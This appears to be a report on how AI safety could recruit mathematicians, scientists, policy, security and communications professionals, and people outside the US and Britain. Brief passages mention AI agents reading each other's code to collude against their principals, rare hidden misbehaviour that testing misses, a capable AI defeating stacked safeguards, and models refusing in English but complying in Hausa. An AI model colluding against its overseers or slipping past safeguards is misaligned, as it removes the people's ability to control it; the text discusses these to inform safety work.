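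Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, is making another attempt to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. His *Math for AI Safety* (2026) arranges the subject by branch of mathematics, so that a logician or a geometer can find the relevant part, and offers open problems that require no experience of AI safety. He has also set up an online collection with eight research agendas. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of its problems, and someone still has to determine which are worth solving.

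In one of Levine's problems, two programs that can read each other's code play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect against a program that behaved identically but had one extra space in its code. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

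Two FairBots appear to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it can act. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they are not. Write *P* for the statement "both FairBots cooperate" and □*P* for "a proof of *P* exists". Löb's theorem says:

if one can prove □*P* → *P*, then one can prove *P*

In this case one can prove □*P* → *P*, because if a proof of *P* existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of *P* does exist, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. A defector can't exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements about the programs, because then no proof exists that the defector will cooperate.

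A real program can't search forever, so it has to stop at proofs of some maximum length *k*. Critch has shown that two such FairBots still cooperate if *k* is large enough, and Levine asks how large *k* must be. If *k* grew with the square of a program's length, two programs of 1,000 symbols might need a proof of about a million symbols. A computer could easily check that proof, though finding it could be much harder. If *k* doubled with every extra symbol, no computer could even store the proof. A newcomer could start by writing two small programs and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

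This problem is well defined, but its importance is harder to judge. AI agents that deal with one another may be able to inspect each other's code, and Levine notes that this could also help them collude against the people they work for. But a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do. Some researchers prefer to have each program simulate the other instead.

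### ARC, ARIA and Resolution

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on what to do when a proof is out of reach. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) collects problems for a conference on alignment theory and mentions that ARC had submitted questions about heuristic arguments. These are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and can change when someone notices a new consideration.

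Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the model misbehaves on one input in 100 million, and a test with a million inputs would almost certainly miss it. Someone who understood the model's structure could still estimate the rate, and would raise the estimate if they found that the conditions tend to occur together. Mathematicians at ARC are trying to find general rules for making and revising such estimates.

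ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, supports work closer to traditional proof. The research it cites on mathematics for safe AI includes methods of verifying neural networks, control systems with mathematical guarantees, and software that translates ordinary mathematics into a form computers can check. A mathematician might try to prove that an AI controller always keeps a machine within its safe range. The proof would depend on a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, so an error in that model could make a correct proof useless.

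Resolution is studying why trained networks perform well on cases they have not seen. Part of this work concerns the loss landscape, a surface that gives a network's error for every setting of its internal numbers. The standard methods of calculus fail at some points on this surface, called singularities. A theorem in algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, lets mathematicians replace them with simpler shapes.

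*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a researcher at Resolution had AI agents write a version of this theorem that a computer could check. The researcher and the agents first drew up a detailed 112-page plan. The agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of code in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Someone doing this job has to choose the right theorem and plan the work, at least until AI can do that too, but can leave most of the individual steps to the agents.

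These organisations have limited room. A mathematician who was leaving a postdoc for AI safety reported in the second half of 2026 that Resolution's learning-theory team had stopped taking applications because it had received too many. Resolution's hiring managers were spending their time on less developed teams. It is unclear whether applications have since reopened. At least in that speciality, more interested mathematicians would not have helped, because the team lacked time to assess the applicants it already had.

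New institutes may provide more places. Besides MAISI, there is RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, whose founders include cryptographers. They point out that cryptography turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then into usable methods, and hope to do the same for AI safety. This will probably be harder, because a cryptographer can define an attack as reading a secret message, while people disagree about what a superintelligent system should do even when nobody is attacking it.

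### Skill in mathematics and strategic judgement

Another objection to recruiting mathematicians is that they may choose the wrong work. A reader of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argued that the people who understood AI risk best entered the field early, so the field's average strategic competence falls as more people join. Someone replied that most institutions manage with a few people of good judgement directing many who have only technical skill. The first reader doubted that even the field's early members had such judgement, because they took until late 2025 to write down a point that seemed obvious afterwards. The point was that solving the safety problems company leaders already recognise may let them release a dangerous system sooner, while less obvious problems remain.

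That point applies particularly to mathematicians, who like clearly stated problems. A company's leaders are also more likely to recognise a problem when it is stated clearly.

Funders and companies may put famous mathematicians in charge of something almost at once, whereas a postdoc who works on one question in an established group can mostly rely on the group's judgement. Tsimerman had studied extinction risk before he received money for an institute, but the next prize-winner to ask for money may not have. Kidd's critic wanted unproven founders to work under a mentor first, and funders could reasonably ask the same of famous newcomers.

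### Philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and physicists

Levine describes five stages in developing an AI system: defining the desired behaviour, deciding how to measure it, training the system, testing it and releasing it. Machine learning researchers concentrate on training and testing. Philosophers, economists and others can help with the definitions and measurements, where mistakes can undermine every later stage. For example, a company may intend its content recommender to benefit users, but leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time people spend on the site. Material that makes users angry or addicted will then score well.

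Philosophers have the most practice with questions such as what counts as a benefit, or when it makes sense to say that software has a goal. One reader of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought that alignment was more a philosophical problem than a mathematical one, and doubted that one could simply direct people to the parts that matter. Philosophers have no test comparable to checking a proof that shows they have found the right definition. They are therefore likely to be most useful alongside someone who can turn a proposed definition into an experiment and see whether it leads to absurd results.

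Economists know how to infer what people believe and want from the choices they make, and the same methods can work on AI agents. Suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments. It knows that treatment B cures 40% of all patients and that treatment A helps only those with a hidden condition. Researchers change the share of patients with the condition and tell the agent each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 50%, it must believe that A cures 80% of the patients who have the condition:

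0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this trick. Under certain assumptions, researchers who know what an agent is trying to achieve, and who see it choose well across enough changes of this kind, can reconstruct its model of what causes what. Levine asks how many experiments they would need if they saw only individual choices, which may vary by chance. Economists also study how to design rules under which self-interested parties behave well, as Bergemann and Morris are doing with their Alignment Project grant.

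The theorem doesn't show where in the network an agent stores its beliefs. Neuroscientists may have an advantage in finding them, because they are used to recording activity inside a system that nobody designed to be understood. They have also developed a theory that treats agents as predictors and a goal as a kind of expectation that the agent tries to make true. In Levine's example, a creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds the cold surprising and puts on a coat.

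PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits from several of these disciplines. Its fellowship lasts about three months and pairs mathematicians, neuroscientists, philosophers and others with AI safety mentors. The neuroscientist Adam Shai did some of his early safety research while affiliated with it. In 2024 he and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the output of a simple hidden process, and found that the model's internal activity matched the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about that process. Shai and one of those colleagues, the physicist Paul Riechers, later founded Simplex, a research group that continues the work. This is a good result for a small programme, although one success doesn't show how many fellows stay in the field.

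Physicists are used to predicting how very large numbers of simple parts will behave together, which is roughly what a theory of neural networks has to do. The Alignment Project is paying Silverstein and Ganguli to attempt such predictions about training. For people at an earlier stage, *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* announced a hackathon that started from safety problems and let participants choose their methods. Its organisers expected most entries to make incremental theoretical progress or test an existing idea. That aim seems realistic for a short event, and the hackathon seems a cheap way to find physicists who enjoy the work.

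Scientists in other fields are also thinking of leaving universities. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers after the United States changed its science funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to remain in academia, down 22 percentage points from what they recalled thinking six months earlier. Most of these researchers would need to learn more about AI than a mathematician would. But they know how to run careful experiments on systems they don't fully understand, and recruiters who visit only mathematics departments will miss them.

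## The case for policy, security and communications professionals

Mathematicians and other scientists would give AI safety more ideas. Some people in the field think it already has more workable ideas than it can use but lacks people who can get governments and companies to adopt them.

### Ideas waiting for someone to adopt them

The mid-2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues this at length. Its author runs CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and admits to having "skin in this game". CeSIA spends much of its time briefing officials.

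SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and its highest score is Anthropic's 35%. A company that copied every good practice already in use at some AI company would score 59%, so copying alone would gain Anthropic 24 of its 65 missing points. The other 41 would require something that no company does yet, which could mean more research or proposals that every company has ignored. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother with.

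Governments can be just as slow. Biosecurity experts have long wanted companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions the idea, but the checks are still not compulsory.

The essay also cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, another Redwood researcher. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. He put it at 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, later raising that to about 19%. These are one person's guesses. Part of the reduction comes from giving technical researchers more time, so the estimates hardly support doing without researchers.

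Few policymakers seem to have considered the worst risks. Of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, CeSIA found that about 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or disempowerment. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control.

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that has since closed, counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. CeSIA's head would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. Nobody has shown what the right ratio is, and some researchers brief officials themselves. But one good proposal from a researcher can keep several advocates busy, so it is odd that researchers outnumber advocates so heavily.

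### What people learn inside government

A former official knows which office can act on a proposal and which can only comment on it. A legislative aide knows when someone is drafting a bill and how short a memo has to be. Lawyers can tell whether an agency already has the power it needs, and lobbyists know who will object and what they might accept instead. Researchers can learn all this, but few of them need it for their research. Governance employers told MATS that they most lacked people with this experience.

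*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* argues that such people are needed because congressional staff barely have time to skim the headlines, let alone assess a strange technical proposal, and most governance research is several steps away from anything they could put into law.

Charbel-Raphael, a co-founder of CeSIA, writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that newcomers with technical backgrounds often treat a meeting with an official as their one chance to deliver an urgent warning. Charbel-Raphael did the same at first. This approach can work on a legislature with hundreds of members, but a government may have only three or four people who matter on AI, and they all know one another. CeSIA now tries to help officials with whatever they are working on. For example, it helped with a G7 questionnaire for AI companies and made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection.

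This knowledge doesn't transfer easily between countries. British members of parliament can force a government to act. In France, Charbel-Raphael would rather brief the two or three relevant advisers to ministers and the president than try to persuade the whole parliament.

### Cloud computing, from memo to rule

One American rule shows where such knowledge matters. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere. The obvious proposal was to restrict renting too.

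*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why that would be difficult. Export law covered goods, software and technology, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, regarded cloud computing as a service. BIS did have some power over what "U.S. persons" may do abroad, but a foreign cloud company could escape a rule based on that power by keeping Americans out of its China sales team. Cloud companies also had no duty to find out where their customers were.

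CSET therefore advised against a restriction at the time. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* told BIS that the costs outweighed the benefits while Chinese chips were not far behind. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, told BIS that rules on renting could be more flexible and precise than rules on chips. (A cloud company can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a chip.)

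A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would count remote access as an export. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and later passed a revised one. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's text defines cloud services too narrowly.

But BIS did not need to wait for Congress to deal with data centres abroad. It had chosen not to attach conditions to the licences under which those data centres bought American chips, although it could already do so, as Tan (2026) pointed out in May in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

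In November it used its power over chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Because the rule controls how a data centre uses the chips, nobody has to decide whether renting out access to them counts as exporting. The rule seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because selling them chips isn't an export, but the bill in Congress would cover those too.

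"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up that was renting around 2,300 newer and faster chips in Indonesia, far above the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

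Three and a half years passed between CSET's first memo and the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang, so the scandal may have mattered more than any memo. The rule's purpose also has more to do with US-China rivalry than with AI safety. Still, a researcher who had only urged BIS to ban cloud access would have identified the problem but given the agency nothing it could lawfully do. A lawyer could have found the route through chip licences, but would have needed a technical colleague to propose a sensible limit. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and supporters of a low limit will need people who can answer the companies' objections.

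### Citizenship, clearance and location

Many people who could learn this work can't take the jobs. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that policy staff usually have to live in or near Washington or Brussels, that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and that others require a law or policy degree.

Horizon runs a part-time online course as well as its policy fellowship in Washington. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) says Horizon can't sponsor visas for the course and generally expects participants to already have the right to work in the United States. The limits are tighter inside government. According to FAU's *SFS FAQ*, most of the federal jobs that students on a federal cybersecurity scholarship go into need a clearance that only citizens can get.

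Foreigners who are eligible for government posts can still face restrictions. According to NOAA Sea Grant's *Knauss 2026 Fellowship Key Talking Points for Applicants* (2024), foreigners applying for a marine policy fellowship may have up to 50% fewer posts to choose from, and dual citizens and permanent residents up to 30% fewer. A federal employee must also keep foreign fellows in sight at all times inside government buildings. AI posts that involve military or intelligence work are probably even harder for foreigners to get. Think tanks and advocacy groups are usually more open, but working there gives less direct experience of government.

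Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these fellowships, like many research fellowships, accepted fewer people than they had room for. Policy organisations publish so little about their hiring needs that outsiders cannot tell whether several hundred a year is too many or far too few.

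### Results from Horizon and TechCongress

The placement programmes publish some results. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's announcement, reports that over 90% of former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. Horizon pays fellows between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year while they work in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The top rate is for a new senior grade, whose fellows typically have at least 12 years' experience. A separate programme places people who already know government in executive offices as quickly as possible. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advert, says more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, with another 35 to follow in 2026.

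TechCongress had placed 130 technologists in Congress by December 2025. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) reports that 35 of them, or 27%, became congressional staff. Elsewhere, TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. Many fellows had never worked in government before (Khan, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, 2026), so the placement can supply the experience that employers want.

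These figures don't show how many people would have gone into government anyway. The best evidence on that comes from outside AI. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* compared fellows with finalists, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years.

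If Horizon's effect were the same size, 90 of every 100 fellows would end up in policy, but 60 would have done so without Horizon, so it would deserve credit for 30 careers. That is still a very good result. The real number could be higher or lower, because Horizon counts think-tank jobs and recruits different people.

A government job isn't necessarily an AI safety job. TechCongress takes no positions on policy, and its fellows work on subjects from climate to criminal justice. But some end up in offices that make AI policy. Rahul Hebbar, one of the five fellows who became staff in 2025, went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls for new technologies.

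### Security specialists

At a frontier lab, security specialists decide which employees and AI agents can access the model weights, watch for intruders and respond to break-ins. Regulators need people with the same background to judge whether a company's security is as good as the company claims.

Zurek cites an analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board in which nearly half the posts at AI labs required information security skills. However, 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and a post that requires some security knowledge isn't always a security job. Respondents to a 2023 survey also often named security experts as a group the field particularly needed. Zurek found very few programmes that train people for security work.

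She thought the value of starting more would depend on how AI changes the profession, and asked for a good forecast. She was thinking of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking. CeSIA's head mentions a news report that a frontier model broke into most of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours, in a test the agency had authorised. Attackers with such tools create more work for defenders, but defenders can use the tools too.

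Suppose AI multiplies the amount of security work by *r* and does a share *a* of it. The work left for people, compared with before, is

*r*(1 − *a*)

If security work triples, demand for people falls only if AI does more than two-thirds of it. People would have 1.5 times as much to do if AI did half the work, and 0.6 times as much if it did four-fifths. Nobody seems to know how much the work is growing at the frontier labs or what share of it AI does. Comparing the labs' security job adverts from late 2026 with those from before Mythos would at least show whether demand is rising or falling.

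Labs in particular should keep some people in security jobs, because an AI system that might misbehave shouldn't be the only protection for the computers it runs on, even if it is better at security than any employee. That is a reason to hire experienced specialists who can decide what to isolate and whom to trust. Someone who has only learned to find common flaws in software is a riskier hire, because AI can already do much of that work.

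### Journalists, campaigners and video makers

A safety organisation has more control over what some communications recruits say than others. Journalists, such as those Tarbell trains, answer to editors, so officials who distrust advocates may believe them. But a good journalist may also conclude that a particular danger is exaggerated, and a funder who wants independent reporting has to accept that.

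Campaigners choose a demand and press for it. In Canada, Samuel Buteau, working alone for the advocacy group ControlAI, brought together members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement about the risk from superintelligence. CeSIA's head credits him with setting off a series of parliamentary hearings. This is impressive for one person, although the account relies on ControlAI's own description.

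Video makers reach far more people. CeSIA arranged for Hugo Travers, France's most-followed news YouTuber, to interview AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The introduction and preparation took less than a day, and the interview has had more than 600,000 views on YouTube. Travers already had the audience, so CeSIA needed someone to connect him with Bengio rather than a video maker of its own.

Communications work can reach a large audience without changing many minds. CeSIA's head cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 53rd percentile. CeSIA also found that most likes on its LinkedIn posts came from people already in its community, and that only direct messages there had reached policymakers. So a recruit who can get a private note to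 the right adviser may be more useful than one with many followers, at least when an adviser can make the decision.

### Organisers who want a halt

People who want to stop the development of more powerful AI have a further reason to prefer political recruits. If nobody will learn how to control superintelligence in time, more researchers won't help much, and only governments can prevent companies from building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once tried to recruit mathematicians, has turned to communications.

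Charbel-Raphael traces part of the disagreement to a technical question. Most current policy adds imperfect safeguards on top of one another, such as testing, monitoring and audits. Suppose there are four, and each fails one time in five. If they fail independently, all four fail together with probability

(1/5)⁴ = 1/625

But a very capable AI system might defeat all the safeguards in the same way, and then the chance would still be one in five. Someone who expects this will see little use in an insider who negotiates a fifth safeguard, and will want organisers who can build public pressure for a ban.

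Charbel-Raphael objects that such campaigners can neglect modest measures with a real chance of passing, such as mandatory incident reporting. The general public also has little direct power. But Charbel-Raphael concedes that insiders can mostly propose only what officials already find respectable, which may not be enough.

Frightening events may not replace the work of organisers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks an event changes minds only if people already believe that such a thing would show AI to be dangerous, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. The head of CeSIA saw something similar after Mythos, when officials worried more about hacking but most did not go on to worry about losing control of AI.

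All this makes a good case for more organisers, especially in countries with almost none. But even a halt would require researchers, because governments would need technical experts to check whether companies and other countries were keeping to an agreement.

### Experience, strategy and party

Experience in politics may teach less than it seems to. An AI governance grantmaker told Zurek that advocates get weak, slow feedback, and that experienced ones often disagree about which of their actions helped. The grantmaker had started that job early in their career, so they had a reason to think experience is overrated. The objection applies much more to strategy than to procedure, because a lawyer soon learns whether an agency has the power to issue a rule but may never learn whether the rule made a catastrophe less likely.

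Persuasive people can therefore do harm by succeeding. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that governments will act too early and lock in bad rules. CSET's analysts studied the idea behind the cloud rule carefully in 2023 and advised against it, which shows how hard the timing is. A talented campaigner who had pushed it through that year would have acted against their advice. CeSIA's head replies that waiting is the greater danger if the chance of a takeover is close to 50%. That depends entirely on the estimate of risk, which lobbying experience can't supply. Advocacy groups need colleagues who can tell them that a demand is wrong and who have the authority to stop the campaign.

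Former officials also come with party ties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* finds that advocates of AI policy could at first place it in whichever existing policy area had the friendliest politics, but that party divisions now seem to be hardening. A former aide's contacts are most useful while their old colleagues hold power. Charbel-Raphael warns that access to ministers and their advisers can vanish after an election.

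The usual remedy is to hire from both parties. Of the five TechCongress fellows who became staff in 2025, two went to Republican members, one to a Democrat and two to committees. Large companies can hire many former staffers as lobbyists, but a safety group that can afford only one will have to choose a party or look for a career civil servant who has worked for both.

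## The case for people outside the United States and Britain

A former congressional aide has contacts in Washington, but probably not in Nairobi or New Delhi. AI safety employers still do most of their hiring in the United States and Britain. In an undated count in the LessWrong thread *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy jobs on 80,000 Hours' board were in San Francisco and 16 were in London, together 69% of the total. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) classed 386 posts on the same board over three years as public-sector jobs. Most were in the United States and Britain, including 215 at the UK AI Security Institute.

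Research is more widely spread. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 21% of them, Chinese ones to 12%, and British and Indian ones to 4% each. These percentages imply about 56,000 articles, so the Observatory must define AI safety far more broadly than McAleese did when he counted 1,100 people. India's output grew almost sixteenfold, the fastest growth among the top ten countries.

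People who want AI safety to recruit more widely make three arguments. The first is that recruiters overlook able people in other countries, which supports hiring researchers and engineers, who can do much the same work anywhere. The second is that local people can influence governments that outsiders can't, which supports hiring advocates, lawyers and former officials who stay in their own countries. The third is that people from a few places share blind spots. That supports hiring people who know other languages and institutions and are willing to disagree with their colleagues.

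### Able people whom recruiters miss

Anna Upreti was one of 15 people who built India's first "sovereign" language model, trained from scratch, and she worked on its safety in 22 Indian languages. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists her as a participant in a British research fellowship. So there are people with rare and relevant experience outside the United States and Britain, but existing programmes already find some of them. About half of MATS's fellows are international, although many of those may come from Europe or Canada.

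Rejected applicants are a better guide to how many people recruiters miss. More than 1,000 people applied to a fellowship in Cape Town that ended up with 10 places. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the rejected applicants were good. But the organisers had room for 15 fellows, and had raised enough for only six when they appealed for donations in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Lack of money, rather than lack of applicants, probably kept the last five places empty.

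Non-technical people may have even fewer chances. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few openings open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

### Governments that outsiders can't reach

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter more to catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume. All three worked with the ILINA Program, which trains young Africans for research on such risks, so they had a stake in the conclusion.

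Some of the reasons given for recruiting in other countries are technical. A country's rules would matter if it had supercomputers that could train dangerous models, or data centres where foreign developers could rent chips, as a Shanghai start-up did in Indonesia. They would also matter if local developers modified powerful models whose weights anyone can download, or if companies hired local people to rate models' answers during training.

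The other reason is that developing countries have shaped international rules before. Through a coalition called the Group of 77, they won consensus decision-making at the United Nations' trade and development conference. They also secured a principle in the climate convention that each country's obligations should take account of its resources and past emissions.

Several governments once argued that cutting emissions would hold back growth. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that such governments will come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, in which case they might oppose limits on it. An advocate who could answer that argument in terms local officials accept would be very useful. The case for local advocates is even stronger in China, where American and British advocates have little hope of influencing the government.

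African organisers already have some access to officials. Michelle Malonza, one of the paper's authors, helped moderate a roundtable with Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology (Digital Watch, *Toward Collective Action*). Thigo and a leader of India's national AI programme also spoke at the launch of a research network on AI safety (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South*). Speaking at an event doesn't commit a government to anything, but the organisers at least have officials they can contact.

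People outside the United States and Britain may be able to do most where governments have few experts. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, who also has a role with the UN's telecommunications agency, writes that African countries enter international AI negotiations with little technical capacity and almost no exposure to AI safety. The organiser thought the people working on AI safety in Africa could be "counted on two hands", but conceded that there was more activity than it seemed from outside after a reader pointed to several other groups.

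### Shared blind spots

The organiser in Ibadan also builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, and has found that what AI systems learn about mental distress from Western data is often wrong for West Africa. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues more broadly that most international AI safety work concerns what powerful models can do, while many of the harms in Africa come from the way institutions use AI.

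Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that researchers' location affects what they study. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that American researchers were first authors of 48.7% of papers on AI bias, and that research priorities differed between countries. But different priorities aren't necessarily better ones. A hospital that relies on a faulty AI tool can do serious harm without making a global catastrophe more likely, and a funder concerned with catastrophe may reasonably leave that problem to others. The organiser replies that AI could gradually erode human oversight where institutions are weak, and that this too could end in catastrophe.

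Testing models in other languages is easier to justify, because it concerns dangers the field already takes seriously. A model might refuse to help with a biological weapon when asked in English but agree when asked in Hausa, and testers who speak only English would miss this.

A recruit's birthplace matters less than what they know and whether they speak up. Someone born elsewhere who studied at Oxford and then spent five years in Berkeley may have much the same blind spots as everyone else there.

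### Programmes in Africa and Asia

ILINA takes students and recent graduates from across Africa and has offered its introductory seminar both online and in Nairobi. In 2026 its fellows attended weekly seminars from April to June, then worked on a project for at least 20 hours a week from August to November, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*. They could choose technical or governance research. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists advising African policymakers among the governance topics, so the programme fits the argument about influence as well as the one about overlooked talent.

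AI Safety South Africa ran the Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI from January to April 2026. The field includes research on how AI agents behave towards one another and how AI can help people cooperate. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists fellows from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India, Brazil and the United States. One fellow built a test of whether AI agents can tell when sharing private information is appropriate. PIBBSS, which recruits scientists from many disciplines, has since brought its own fellowship to the city.

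Impact Academy sends people from around the world to work in person at partner organisations. Its entry requirements, which Jude Ogar reproduced on a site that lists opportunities, included knowledge of machine learning, shown for example by a first-author paper, and outstanding academic results, such as a score in the top 1% on a standardised test. People who meet these requirements have probably already had good offers.

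| Programme | Location | Who can apply | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, 2026 | Remote, with occasional meetings | Africans with a degree by August 2026 and a background suited to their track | $5,000 |
| Cooperative AI, 2026 | Cape Town | Exceptional people at any career stage | $3,000 a month, flights, accommodation |
| PIBBSS, 2026–27 | Cape Town | PhD students, postdocs and others with similar research experience | $3,000 a month, flights, accommodation, workday meals |
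| Impact Academy, 2024 call | Partner organisations | People with strong machine learning, programming and academic records | Full funding for 3–6 months |

Singapore's AI safety hub, SASH, began as a local centre and now recruits experts in AI agents, verification and testing from around the world, according to *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*. This will probably do more to build Singapore's expertise than to help overlooked graduates in the rest of Asia.

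Data on later careers are poor. ILINA Program (2024) reported that alumni had gone on to other fellowships, including one at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal for money to raise stipends, adds that some work at leading governance organisations, but gives no numbers. Impact Academy's placement figures do not seem to be public, and the Cape Town fellows finished too recently to have done much since. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, all from other regions.

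Condor Camp, a short programme held in South Africa in November 2024, published unusually specific results on Manifund. Six of its roughly 25 participants helped found the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute. That is a good result for one camp, although founding a student group is only a first step towards a career in AI safety.

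### Visas, distance and recommendations

Foreigners can usually join an American fellowship more easily than they can take an American job. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visas and can often offer a place in London to someone who has trouble getting a visa. However, *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a programme near Boston that could not sponsor visas.

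A fellow who then gets a permanent job needs a different visa, usually the H-1B for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B applications. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security then proposed a $103,265 fee through normal rule-making, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). In September 2026 Trump extended the blocked fee to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes further restrictions he introduced at the same time. Employers hiring that month couldn't know what a visa would cost.

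Such a fee would burden small organisations most. It would add about 29% to the first-year cost of hiring an alignment researcher at Anthropic's advertised salary of $350,000, but 95% for a generalist at Kairos's starting salary of $105,000.

Some people can't move even with a visa. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that people in mid-career often have too settled a life to leave their city, however convinced they are of the risks. They could work remotely, but time zones limit how much they see of their colleagues. Two people who work from nine to five in places *d* hours apart share

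8 − *d*

working hours, or none if *d* is between 8 and 12. In winter, someone in Nairobi shares five hours with London and none with San Francisco. São Paulo shares three with San Francisco. A recruit in East Africa should therefore look for a supervisor in Europe, unless one of them is happy to work in the evening.

Distance matters less for computing power. Africa has 19% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa*. But a researcher in Cape Town can rent a computer in another country, so the obstacle is usually money. The Cape Town fellowship budgeted 2% of its costs for computing, or about $410 per fellow, compared with $20,000 at MATS (Opportunity Desk, 2026). A cloud company also donated computing to the Cape Town fellows, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a gap that large must affect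 which experiments they can attempt.

Contacts may be harder to supply than computers. Technical employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, and a graduate in Nairobi is less likely to know those people. Surveys at Condor Camp suggest that a short course does little to fix this lack of contacts. The number of participants who worried about lacking knowledge fell from 15 to 8, but the number worried about lacking a network fell only from 11 to 9. Working with a well-known mentor for three months should help more, because the mentor can then write a recommendation that employers trust.

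### Moving people, hiring them remotely or funding groups at home

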